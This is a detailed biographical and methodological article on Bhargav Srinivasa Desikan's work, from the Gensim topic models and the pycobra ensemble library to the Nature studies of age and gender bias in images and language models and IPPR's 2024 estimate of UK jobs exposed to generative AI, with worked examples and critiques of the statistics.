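# Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan: from computational text analysis to AI policy at IPPR

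## Education, early posts and text-analysis software

Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan is a computational social scientist who studies society with large datasets and computer models. He first wrote open-source software, much of it for analysing text, and later gave up a doctorate in computer science for policy research. His best-known work is a 2024 estimate that generative AI put up to 8 million jobs in the United Kingdom at risk, which he and the economist Carsten Jung made at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. He has since left IPPR. The Oxford Internet Institute lists him as a doctoral student since September 2025 and as AI and Tech Lead at the Autonomy Institute, another British research organisation.

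### Studies and posts before IPPR

Srinivasa Desikan took his first degree in computer science at BITS Pilani, an Indian university, with a minor in philosophy, economics and politics. He more likely graduated in 2017 than in 2016. The author note in Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2022), *Misalignment Between Skills Discovered, Disseminated, and Deployed in the Knowledge Economy*, gives 2016, but in the funding applications he shared on GitHub, reproduced in uithub's *Personal Material*, he was a third-year student in 2016 and still finishing in 2017. One of the 2017 applications proposed a program to detect fake news. In it he credited his social science courses with drawing him to computational social science, and said he hoped to do a PhD in the field.

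In the summer of 2016 he worked on Gensim, a Python library for analysing large collections of text, through Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to write code for open-source projects. By 2017 he was at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, in the Lille team MODAL (Models of Data Analysis and Learning), first as a student researcher and then as a research engineer. By 2018, according to a speaker's biography from PyData, a conference series on data analysis in Python, he was at the University of Chicago, studying for the MA in computational social science that he finished in 2020.

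At Chicago he did his research at the Knowledge Lab, where the sociologist James Evans brings together social scientists and AI researchers. In his introduction to a 2019 summer school at the Santa Fe Institute, he listed his fields as the science of science and fairness in machine learning. He then began a doctorate in computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and stayed two years. According to IPPR, he left halfway through to work full time on the effects of AI and computing on society. He must have left between September 2022, when he was still a doctoral student according to his article with Evans, and October 2023, when IPPR published his first report.

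### Topic models and the Gensim project

Natural language processing (NLP) means computer methods for analysing and producing human language. Much of it starts crudely, by ignoring word order and counting how often each word occurs in each document. A topic model is a statistical model that uses these counts to find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. The standard version, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. The topics are not specified in advance. In Srinivasa Desikan's tutorial for Gensim, the program found five topics in about 1,300 news reports, and the most likely words in one topic were "mobile", "users", "net", "use" and "phone". The model does not name its topics, but a person reading that list would call this one technology.

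LDA gives each topic a single vocabulary for the whole collection, which works less well when the collection covers a century of newspapers rather than a year. The tutorial uses an example from the computer scientist David Blei, who compared an 1880 article in the journal *Science* on the brain of the orangutan with a much later paper on the visual cortex of the owl monkey. The subject is nearly the same, but the two texts share few words, so a program that compares word counts will miss the connection.

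Blei and John Lafferty designed the dynamic topic model for this case. The user cuts the collection into time slices, and each topic's word probabilities in one slice start from those in the slice before. In an invented example, a newspaper archive has a topic about telephones that contains only three words. The model keeps a score for each word in each slice and turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

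| Word | 1995: score, probability | 2005: score, probability | 2015: score, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| landline | 2.0, 67% | 1.5, 42% | 0.5, 16% |
| text | 1.0, 24% | 1.5, 42% | 1.5, 42% |
| app | 0.0, 9% | 0.5, 16% | 1.5, 42% |

The model treats this as one topic even though its leading word has changed. A 1995 article on landlines and a 2015 article on apps can therefore count as similar, because each uses the version of the telephone topic from its own time.

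An assumption about how far the scores can move keeps the topic coherent. Each new score equals the old one plus a random step from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance the user sets. Gensim's default variance of 0.005 makes a typical step about 0.07, which changes a word's weight by about 7 per cent. The jumps in the table are far larger, so the model would produce them with the default setting only if the articles gave strong evidence for them.

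The variance setting matters a lot in practice. Srinivasa Desikan's tutorial divides its news reports into three months, and with the default variance the word "film" slips from 0.59 per cent of its topic to 0.57 and then 0.55. With the variance ten times higher, "film" ranks first in a topic about films and awards, then eighth in the second month and sixteenth in the third, by which time "music" ranks first and the list is mostly about pop songs. The output alone doesn't show whether the news changed that much or the model stopped tracking the same topic. Anyone who uses such a model to show that a debate has shifted has therefore partly determined the size of the shift by choosing the variance.

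Srinivasa Desikan made the method easier to use. He had wanted it for an undergraduate project on how research topics in computer science change over time, but the existing program, from Blei's group, was in C++ and had little documentation. Gensim could call that program but had no version of its own. He translated the code into Python and kept a diary of the work, Srinivasa (2016), *Bhargav’s Google Summer of Code 2016 Live-Blog*. The translation first ran in early July, but its results did not yet match the original's. Some of the bugs he then found were mistakes in variable names, and one was a plus sign swapped with a minus. In August he spent days on strange output caused by a wrongly numbered word list.

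At the end of July he compared the two programs on one set of news articles. His version scored higher on coherence, a measure of how well a topic's leading words belong together, but ran about ten times slower. The higher coherence surprised him, but it probably means little, because a faithful translation should produce much the same topics and he used only one collection. According to the later tutorial, the Python version is still five to seven times slower than the C++ version because of one optimisation routine. The advantage of the Python version was that users could read and change the code, and use it to analyse documents from outside the original collection. Gensim's list of ideas for future contributors, the *Ideas Scrapyard*, credits him with the implementation and includes a request for someone to make it run on several processors.

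### pycobra: combining predictions

At Inria he worked on ensemble methods, a more general area of machine learning with no special link to language. An ensemble method combines the answers of several programs that have learned from the same data to predict the same quantity but disagree. He and the Inria researcher Benjamin Guedj released a Python library of these methods, which they described in *Pycobra* (Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan, 2017) in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Guedj and three other statisticians had already published the main method, COBRA, in 2016. The new work was the software, which accepts any predictor that follows Python's usual conventions and draws charts to compare predictors.

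COBRA combines predictions by using them to find similar past cases, instead of averaging the predictions themselves. It keeps a past case if, for enough of the predictors, the prediction for that case is close to the prediction for the new one. Its answer is the mean of the real outcomes in the cases it keeps.

Say that three predictors estimate the monthly rent of a new flat at £1,000, £1,100 and £1,050. "Close" means within £50, and four past flats are available. (The figures are invented.)

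| Past flat | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Actual rent | Predictions within £50 of the new flat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £980 | £1,120 | £1,040 | £1,150 | 3 |
| B | £1,030 | £1,060 | £1,200 | £1,090 | 2 |
| C | £1,040 | £1,300 | £1,250 | £1,400 | 1 |
| D | £700 | £750 | £720 | £690 | 0 |

If the user requires at least two predictors to agree, COBRA keeps flats A and B and estimates £1,120, the mean of £1,150 and £1,090. That is higher than all three predictions, so no ordinary average of them could produce it. It may well be right, since all three predictions were too low for flat A and might be too low again here. If all three predictors must agree, only flat A is left and the estimate is £1,150. If one is enough, flat C is included too and the estimate rises to £1,213. pycobra can choose these settings by trying many combinations and keeping the one that predicts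 best. The past cases in the table should be ones that the predictors were not trained on, because a predictor looks more accurate than it is on its own training data.

A fixed cut-off has the odd effect of counting a prediction £50 away in full and ignoring one £51 away. A follow-up paper, Guedj and Srinivasa Desikan (2019), *Kernel-Based Ensemble Learning in Python*, replaced the cut-off with weights that shrink smoothly as the gap grows, and named the new method KernelCobra. In the rent example, one reasonable weighting gives flat A 58 per cent of the total weight, flat B 28, flat C 13 and flat D almost none, for an estimate of about £1,165.

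Proofs show that the library's combined predictors do no worse than the best single predictor, apart from an error term that vanishes as the data grow. Results with limited data are more mixed. The 2020 journal version of *Kernel-Based Ensemble Learning in Python* compares the methods on six datasets. On four of them the original COBRA did worse than ridge regression, a simple and very old technique, and on one its error was more than three times as large. KernelCobra improved on COBRA on all six and had the lowest error of any method on four. But in each of those four, its lead over the runner-up was smaller than the reported spread in its own error. The evidence is good that smooth weights beat the cut-off on average, but much weaker that KernelCobra beats a well-chosen single predictor.

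Other statisticians have extended the method. KernelCobra measures the gap for each predictor separately, whereas *Gradient COBRA* (2023) treats all the predictions for a case as one point in space and measures a single distance, which reduces the computation and allows a faster search for the best settings. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, the library's code dates from March 2017 and last changed in May 2020, and 122 GitHub users had starred it by April 2024. That is a respectable number for an academic package but far fewer than Gensim has.

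### The 2018 textbook

In June 2018, Packt, a publisher of programming manuals, released *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (Srinivasa-Desikan, 2018). The 306-page book is written for programmers who have a collection of text and a question about it. It assumes some knowledge of Python and school mathematics.

The book follows the order in which someone would analyse text. It opens with the case for text analysis and a refresher on Python, then moves to cleaning the text and splitting it into words with spaCy, a library for processing language. Gensim turns the result into vectors, the lists of numbers that other programs need as input. The next three chapters cover grammar. Given the sentence "Inria hired two engineers in Lille", spaCy can mark "hired" as a verb, recognise Inria as an organisation and Lille as a place, and identify the engineers as the people Inria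 hired. Two chapters then cover topic models, which analyse whole collections of documents rather than single sentences. After that, the book covers sorting documents into groups with the library scikit-learn and measuring how similar two documents are.

The book doesn't reach embeddings until its twelfth chapter. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or text, placed so that similar meanings lie close together. In plain word counts, "doctor" and "nurse" are separate entries, no more related than "doctor" and "gravel". Word2Vec, the method the book teaches, trains a small neural network to predict which words appear near which others, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word,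 but two are enough to show the idea. If "nurse" is (0.9, 0.2), "doctor" is (0.8, 0.3) and "gravel" is (0.1, 0.9), the cosine is 0.99 for nurse and doctor and 0.32 for nurse and gravel. This chapter matters most for Srinivasa Desikan's own work, because he later used embeddings in his research on words, images and job skills.

The last three chapters cover deep learning (neural networks with many layers) using the Keras library, and end with sentiment analysis and chatbots. At an all-night hackathon in June 2016, his team had already built a chatbot that used topic models and document embeddings to match a question with similar earlier ones, and then called in a human expert on the subject.

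These closing chapters are now the most dated. The book teaches readers to generate text with a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and tends to lose coherence over long passages. Four months after the book came out, Google published BERT, the model that moved most NLP research to the newer transformer design. Large language models now write, summarise and hold conversations far better than anything a reader could have built from these chapters. Gensim's developers removed its summarisation tool in 2021. For sentiment analysis, a language model can now sort reviews into favourable and hostile from a one-line instruction, whereas the book's readers had to collect labelled examples first. A small trained classifier still makes sense for someone with fifty million reviews and a limited budget.

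Much of the rest is still in use. People still have to clean their data. spaCy's taggers run quickly on an ordinary computer and give the same answer every time, which is useful when a researcher needs to count every company named in a newspaper archive. Embeddings are more common than in 2018 because many chatbots use them to find relevant documents before answering. Word2Vec itself has mostly given way to models that take the sentence into account, whereas Word2Vec represents "bank" the same way whether it refers to a river or to money. Topic models have newer rivals that group documents by their embeddings, and a language model can also propose themes for a collection. Social scientists still use the older topic models, partly because they give the proportion of each topic in each document, which can go straight into a statistical analysis.

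## Research on words, images, skills and bias

Word2Vec learns only from text, so it has no data on what a lemon looks like. From 2020, Srinivasa Desikan and several groups of co-authors studied meaning in images as well as text, and used embeddings to study education, jobs and stereotypes. Douglas Guilbeault, now at Stanford's business school, worked on many of these papers.

### Words as colours

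The first project, *comp-syn* (short for "computational synaesthesia"), began at a Santa Fe Institute summer school. Srinivasa Desikan, Hull and colleagues (2020) asked whether the colours in pictures associated with a word carry part of its meaning. They collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of about 40,000 English words. Their software sorts the colours into eight groups, on a scale where equal distances look equally different to the human eye. It represents each word with eight numbers, or sixteen if the user also wants the spread, compared with about 300 in Word2Vec.

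To compare two words, the program averages their colour shares and measures how far each word departs from that average. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two words' shares of colour i, and mᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 for words with the same colour shares and 1 for words with no colour in common. If there are only two colours, a word that is 90 per cent yellow and 10 per cent blue scores 0.53 against a word with the opposite shares. Two words with shares of 60/40 and 50/50 score 0.007.

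Pictures for a concrete word such as "pyramid" tend to concentrate in a few colours, whereas pictures for an abstract word such as "concept" contain a wide mix. The colours for two abstract words are therefore usually more alike than those for two concrete words. The team compared these colour similarities with people's ratings of how concrete each word is. A linear fit explained 96 per cent of the variation in concreteness, compared with 17 per cent for Word2Vec.

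The gap between 96 and 17 per cent overstates colour's advantage. Word2Vec similarity follows concreteness along a curve, and its figure rose to more than 99 per cent once the team allowed for that. Colour still came out ahead on a stricter measure of fit, but by a much smaller margin. The percentages also seem to describe averages over 40 groups of word pairs, and averaging removes most of the scatter between individual pairs.

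A second test used more than 8,000 adjective-noun pairs, some literal ("bushy beard") and some metaphorical ("rough customer"). A classifier using only the colours labelled 92 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 95 per cent for one using only Word2Vec. The colours did better when both classifiers had just a few numbers per word. The method gives a compact and readable supplement to text, but it depends on which images Google ranks highly for a word. Models trained on images and captions together, such as OpenAI's CLIP, were released within months and capture far more visual information than colour alone.

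Much of the same group then studied sequences of letters. *Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) found that a language model that reads words character by character places real words, pronounceable made-up words such as "flought" and random strings in distinct but overlapping regions of its embedding space.

### Skills in research, teaching and job adverts

Srinivasa Desikan worked with James Evans on *Misalignment Between Skills Discovered, Disseminated, and Deployed in the Knowledge Economy*, which examines whether American universities discover and teach the skills that employers want. An earlier study co-written by Evans, *Skill discrepancies between research, education, and jobs reveal the critical need* (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2018), compared mentions of skills in research, courses and job adverts. *Misalignment* instead uses the full text of 2.8 million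 research abstracts, 860,000 course syllabi and 8 million job adverts from 2010–2018.

The documents had no skill labels, so the two researchers used the text itself as a stand-in for skills. They trained doc2vec, a relative of Word2Vec that represents each document as a list of 100 numbers, on all three collections together so that they could compare adverts with syllabuses. They then averaged the lists for each university or employer and measured the angle between pairs of averages. A small angle means the content is similar, and 90° means it is unrelated. They defined a group's diversity as the typical angle between randomly chosen pairs.

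| Pairs drawn from | Research | Teaching | Job adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | 71° | 46° | 79° |
| The same state | 51° | 43° | 78° |
| The same city area | 51° | 42° | 77° |

Research clusters by place, as the drop from 71° to 51° shows. Jobs hardly cluster at all, since every city needs accountants, builders and cooks. Everywhere, teaching varies the least. Srinivasa Desikan and Evans concluded that education is too uniform for the economy it serves, and suggested that this is because specialised researchers do the teaching.

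The measurements don't support that conclusion well, because the angle captures how much institutions differ from one another, not how much each one offers. For example, two universities might both teach physics and history. If physics is (1, 0) and history is (0, 1), both universities average (0.5, 0.5) and the angle between them is 0°. If one employer hires only physicists and another hires only historians, the angle between the employers is 90°. The universities supply exactly what the employers need, yet the method would show a severe mismatch.

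The paper's check suggests that something like this happened. Syllabi are on average 64° apart within a field and 82° apart across fields, but the averages for whole institutions are only 46° apart, so most of the variety must lie within institutions. Averaging over more documents also pulls results towards the middle, and the data contain about 720 syllabi per teaching institution but at most about 195 adverts per employer.

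The syllabi and job adverts also differ in coverage. The syllabi come from a collection that holds 5 to 10 per cent of English-language courses, while the adverts include restaurant and construction work that few universities aim to teach. Srinivasa Desikan and Evans acknowledged these gaps and made no causal claim. Their finding that research clusters by region is more convincing because it compares research only with other research.

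At EPFL, he also applied text analysis to the history of technology. *Traces of responsibility* (Chachereau, Gupta and Srinivasa Desikan, 2023) presented work on the language of safety in a million patents, alongside a wider project on historical US patents.

### Age and gender in online pictures

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found stronger gender bias in online images than in online text. The *Nature* paper lists Srinivasa Desikan as the fourth of six authors and gives his affiliation as IPPR.

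The following year, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) asked whether the internet makes women look younger than they are in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, also published in *Nature*. Because age has a true value, researchers can check stereotypes about it against facts. Guilbeault and Solène Delecourt, of the University of California, Berkeley, designed the study. Guilbeault analysed the data and wrote the paper, and he and Srinivasa Desikan developed the computer methods and collected the data.

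The team started from 3,495 social categories, which are English nouns for people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". They used Google Images results from August 2020 that the earlier project had gathered. Three paid coders judged the gender and age band of each face. The team also added existing collections of pictures and video stills, bringing the total to about 1.4 million images. Women were younger than men in every collection.

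| Pictures | How the age was obtained | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|
| Google, social categories | Human coders | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia, social categories | Human coders | 0.71 of an age band |
| IMDb, celebrities | Birth date and date of photo | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Birth date and date of photo | 3.3 years |
| Google, celebrities | Birth date and date of photo | 5.4 years |
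| UTK, faces from across the web | Software estimates | 5.1 years |

The first two rows can't be converted exactly to years because the coders' age bands for adults range from 7 years wide (18–24) to 20 years wide (35–54). A gap of 0.37 could mean roughly three to seven years.

Celebrities appear in about half of the 1.4 million pictures, and the largest collections with true ages contain only celebrities. The best-known figure, the 6.5-year age gap between men and women on IMDb, compares people's real ages. It therefore reflects which men and women become famous and stay on camera, and doesn't show that anyone looks younger online than in life. Guilbeault and colleagues accepted that hiring and status in entertainment probably explain the gap. For ordinary occupations, the evidence is the coders' judgement of Google's pictures. That evidence is reasonably good because the coders showed no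 gender bias in a separate test on faces of known age, and searches from six cities around the world gave similar results.

The team used US census figures to rule out the possibility that women are younger in pictures of workers because working women are younger. The figures cover the median ages of men and women from 2019 to 2023, but only for five broad industries. In sales, women's median age was higher than men's in every year, whereas Google's images showed older men. Production and services had the same reversal.

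The census data don't break down age by gender within individual occupations, so the comparison can't show whether female surgeons are younger than male surgeons. But women are probably not much younger than men in the average job, since men and women in the workforce have similar ages overall and, across nearly 600 occupations in 2023, the share of women had no correlation with the workers' median age. Differences within individual occupations could still cancel out. If female surgeons were five years younger than their male colleagues and female shop managers five years older, pictures of younger female surgeons would be accurate. Such an age gap is plausible in professions that women entered in large numbers only recently.

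Some coverage omitted this distinction. The summary in Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* mentions doctors and bankers, then says the census shows no age differences between men and women "in these roles".

The same missing data weakens the claim about status. According to the paper's abstract, the age gap is "starkest" for occupations with higher status and earnings. But the correlation between an occupation's status and the chance that men look older in its pictures is only about 0.08, which, when squared, means that status accounts for 0.6 per cent of the variation. For both an official measure of prestige and median earnings, the correlation is 0.11, or 1.2 per cent of the variation. There is probably some link between status and the age gap, but it is very weak, and part of it may reflect real ages.

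### Language models and the search experiment

Makeup, filters and camera angles can't affect text, so the team looked for the same pattern in nine language models. Their main example was GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. They built a female pole from 50 sentences such as "she is a girl" and a male pole from matching sentences about a boy, and did the same for young and old. They then gave each social category a gender score, the difference between its distances to the two poles. If "intern" were 0.30 from the female pole and 0.40 from the male one, it would score 0.10 towards female. Evans and two colleagues had developed the original method for older embeddings. The review *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents both *Nature* papers as extensions of it.

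Across all 3,495 categories, the gender and age scores had a correlation of 0.87, far stronger than any in the status analysis. "Chairman of the board" scored as old and male, and "intern" as young and female. The scores are for whole roles, so they don't show whether the model treats a female lawyer as younger than a male one. The census offers a fairer comparison here, and in it, occupations with more women do not have younger workers. The match is loose because many of the categories are not occupations, but it is hard to explain a correlation of 0.87 as a reflection of the real workforce.

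The pattern also appeared in the other eight models, which range from Word2Vec to GPT-4 and were trained on text collected between 2013 and 2023. This is good evidence about a decade of internet writing, but weaker evidence about how current chatbots behave, because they go through much more training after the initial training on such text.

The team ran an experiment in November 2023, which 459 Americans completed, to test whether the pictures affect people's beliefs. One group searched Google Images for occupations, chose and uploaded a picture for each, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars before making its estimates. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

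This doesn't prove that image searches cause the perceived gap to widen by 5.46 years, although one of the experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) took it as proof. The experiment assigned participants to the two groups at random, but they chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women could search for "professional dancer", pick a young woman and then give a low age without learning anything from Google.

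The control group is a better guide to the effect of searching. Its members gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they associated with women, and the gap was 0.84 years larger in the group that searched for occupations. That difference is the paper's closest estimate of an effect of searching, but it compares a gender measure based on chosen pictures with one based on stated beliefs. The 5.46 figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Compared with the control group's averages, estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man, a gap of 2.39 years. The larger figure probably includes differences between occupations, although the paper describes it as holding occupation constant.

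The evidence on hiring is even less direct. Control participants gave higher ideal hiring ages for jobs they associated with men, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations. They had not searched for pictures of the jobs, so the result describes beliefs they already held.

### ChatGPT's résumés and tests of newer models

In the last part of the paper, the team tested ChatGPT as both a writer and a judge of résumés. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to write 20 résumés for each pairing of the same 54 occupations with 32 names, 16 female and 16 male, for a total of 34,560. (The paper dates this to June 2024, but OpenAI released the model that July, so one of these details must be slightly wrong.) The prompt asked for a date of birth. Applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience than those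 with male names.

The team then had the model score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women. Over 30 years that comes to 1.2 points, which is small but could decide a ranking of similar candidates. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. These results are more mixed than Marian Blanco Ruiz, a communication researcher, suggested when she commented for Science Media Centre Spain and concluded that women are rated as less competent than men.

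The design also makes it hard to tell where the scoring gap comes from. The model scored résumés it had written, and those under male names described more experience, so part of the gap could come from applying the same standard to different texts. A cleaner test would have the model score the same résumé twice, with only the name changed. The prompt also matters, because American applicants rarely state their date of birth, and a real employer's software would have to infer age from graduation dates and work history.

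Outside experts mostly accepted the findings and asked for further research. In a commentary in *Nature*, quoted by Scimex, the sociologist Ana Macanovic wrote that AI models actively reproduce biased perceptions as well as absorbing them. Blanco Ruiz wanted qualitative work on class and race. Another Spanish commentator pointed out that the census data and the participants were all American, and that nobody yet knows how the norms of particular industries end up in AI models. According to Stanford (2025), the researchers criticised companies for relying too much on simple filtering to remove bias.

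GPT-4o mini is now an old model, and most tests of newer ones have produced different results on gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest kind of ChatGPT model, favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points. Ten favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used identical qualifications in a Japanese setting and found that four of five models scored female names higher, with no significant difference in the fifth.

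In November 2026 the journal *PNAS* published an experiment on gender bias in AI résumé writing and screening, covering six models and 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. A classifier could also identify applicants' gender from the wording of the AI-written résumés 81 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had removed direct references to it. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much smaller scale in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*. GPT-5 suggested much the same jobs to men and women across 24 invented profiles of young Italian graduates, but described the women as empathetic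 and the men as strategic.

Image generators have changed less, at least the older ones that researchers have tested. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), DALL·E 3 and Ideogram gave grey hair to men at work much more often than to women, which fits the age pattern in the *Nature* paper. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which covers only gender, found that men appeared in 76 per cent of 8,000 pictures of workers from four generations of Stable Diffusion, with no steady improvement from one generation to the next.

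Most of the later résumé tests don't compare older women with older men, the comparison on which the *Nature* paper's central claim depends. The closest evidence on age comes from *BiasLab* (2026), in which nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when judging general statements about hiring. The preference for older workers therefore seems to have lasted longer than the preference for men. But the statements did not mention gender, and *BiasLab* recommends repeating the test for men and women separately.

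## The 2024 IPPR estimate of jobs exposed to generative AI

In *Transformed by AI*, published in March 2024, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan estimated how much of the UK's work generative AI could speed up, then what might happen to jobs if employers used it wherever they could. Their estimates ranged from no jobs lost to 7.9 million, which headlines rounded up to 8 million.

### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

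The IPPR team used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and matched those tasks to the occupations in the UK's Labour Force Survey with a conversion table from other researchers. They then gave GPT-4 about 22,000 tasks, each with the name of its occupation, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether a person using GPT-4 or a similar model could do the task at least 50 per cent faster. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that received a yes, and the national figures weight the answers by hours worked.

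A task can count as exposed even if a person still does most of it. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noted that counting only the tasks AI could do alone would give a much lower figure.

They ran the exercise twice, first for "here and now" AI, meaning generative AI as it was available in early 2024, and then for integrated AI. For the second run, they told GPT-4 to imagine a system as capable as itself that was connected to an organisation's data and software and could carry out tasks. They also told it to answer no if a task involved authority, high stakes or a lot of empathy, or if the employer would first have to reorganise the work, for example by installing cameras. The result for integrated AI therefore depends partly on their own view of which tasks society would hand over, as well as on what the technology can do.

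In their examples, analysing sales trends to forecast demand scored yes in both runs. Checking that a company keeps to its labour agreements scored yes only for integrated AI, which could search the agreements and reports from staff. Fitting window frames and leading a university class discussion scored no in both runs. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan thought AI could technically lead the discussion, but only if universities redesigned their teaching.

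To check GPT-4's answers, they scored a sample of tasks themselves. They agreed with GPT-4 on 87 per cent of tasks for here and now AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. The 76 per cent is better evidence that GPT-4's answers were reliable. Only 11 per cent of all tasks were exposed to here and now AI, so if the sample was typical, answering no every time would have matched GPT-4 on 89 per cent. For integrated AI, 59 per cent of tasks were exposed, so giving the same answer every time would have matched GPT-4 on at most 59 per cent.

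A second check, on 250 tasks, gave a correlation of 0.8. Yes-or-no answers with that correlation must agree almost 90 per cent of the time, so this check presumably used a different sample from the one that gave 76 per cent, or a later version of the instructions. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had tuned the instructions using their own judgements, which accounts for some of the agreement, and they mention no scorers from outside the project.

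### Which work scored highest

Eleven per cent of tasks were exposed to "here and now" AI and 59 per cent to "integrated" AI. Office work accounted for most of the exposure in both cases.

| Type of task | Exposed to here and now AI | Exposed to integrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive cognitive and analytical | 19% | 70% |
| Organisational and strategic | 13% | 78% |
| Non-repetitive cognitive and analytical | 8% | 72% |
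| Interpersonal and communication | 5% | 40% |
| Manual, operational and technical | 0% | 10% |

The last column doesn't quite match the total of 59 per cent. Interpersonal tasks take up 32 per cent of hours and manual tasks about 18 per cent, so even if all other work were 78 per cent exposed, the average would be only 54 per cent. The figures by type may count tasks without weighting them by hours.

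Personal assistants and other secretaries had the highest exposure to "here and now" AI, at 69 per cent, followed by human resources administrators at 68 per cent and writers, translators and marketing associates at 65 per cent. Women were more exposed in this first phase because they hold more of the secretarial and administrative jobs. Few well-paid jobs were highly exposed at first, but exposure to integrated AI was fairly even across wage levels.

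Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found that men and women in Britain were equally exposed, which differs from IPPR's finding. They had nine language models rate tasks and weighted the ratings by how important workers said each task was in their own job. The two findings can both be true, because tasks a chatbot can do alone count fully in this index and tasks that need integration count half, which places it between IPPR's two measures.

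The finding on entry-level work is harder to defend. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan reported that jobs needing less experience had exposure 16 percentage points higher on average. They measured experience with the US database's "job zones", which sort whole occupations into five levels of preparation. This compares occupations that need different amounts of training, so it can't show whether a junior accountant is more exposed than a senior one. A gap of 16 points per level is also hard to reconcile with an average exposure of 11 per cent, since many jobs at the lowest level are manual. Henseke and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Graduates ranked about 25 percentile points higher for exposure than people with only secondary-level qualifications, and workers in their twenties ranked below those aged 30 to 59.

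### Six scenarios and the 40 per cent rule

In every scenario, employers use AI wherever it speeds up a task, but what they do with the time saved differs. Under augmentation, workers keep their jobs and produce more or better output, while under displacement, fewer workers produce the same output.

| Scenario | Here and now AI: jobs lost | Here and now AI: added output | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: added output |
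|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 0 | £92bn (4% of GDP) | 0 | £305bn (13.4%) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1%) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3%) |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | £0 | 7.9 million | £0 |

(The £64 billion should probably be 2.8 per cent of GDP, judging by the other percentages.)

The central scenario combines the two outcomes using a simple rule. If more than 40 per cent of a job's tasks are exposed, employers hold output steady and cut staff; below that, everyone stays and output rises. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan assumed this threshold, which has a large effect on jobs near it.

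If an employer has 100 workers who all do the same job and spend 60 per cent of their working time on exposed tasks, the job is above the threshold and the employer cuts staff. The number of workers cut depends on what "50 per cent faster" means. It could mean that a task takes half the time, or that a worker does 1.5 times as much in an hour, so the task takes two-thirds of the time.

| | Half the time | 1.5 times the speed |
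|---|---|---|
| Workers needed for the other tasks | 40 | 40 |
| Workers needed for the exposed tasks | 30 | 40 |
| Total needed | 70 | 80 |
| Jobs lost | 30 | 20 |

If the employer kept all 100 workers instead, they could produce 43 per cent more on the first reading and 25 per cent more on the second. If 42 per cent of tasks were exposed, the employer would cut 21 jobs on the first reading and 14 on the second, but at 38 per cent it would cut none.

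The same ambiguity affects the question put to GPT-4. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan followed "GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. That study required the time for a task to fall by at least half, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). "At least 50 per cent faster" is an easier test if GPT-4 reads it as 1.5 times the speed.

The published figure of 7.9 million falls between the results of the two readings. About 33 million people work in the UK. If 59 per cent of their work took half the time, employers could produce the same output with 9.7 million fewer people. If that work were done at 1.5 times the speed, they would need 6.5 million fewer. The published figure may differ because of how the researchers treated part-time work or which workers they included, but the description of the method is too brief to tell.

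### Matching displaced workers to other jobs

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also asked where the displaced workers in the central scenario might go. They used embeddings to compare written descriptions of tasks, much as Srinivasa Desikan and Evans had compared syllabuses with job adverts. This part of the report draws most directly on his earlier work, and it cites his 2018 textbook for the method.

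The comparison uses only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, since a displaced worker can still offer those to an employer. In an invented example, an office administrator's remaining tasks might include greeting visitors and checking deliveries. The program looks for surviving jobs with similarly worded tasks, such as a bar supervisor who greets customers and checks stock. It also compares seniority, so that it doesn't match a manager with a trainee's job.

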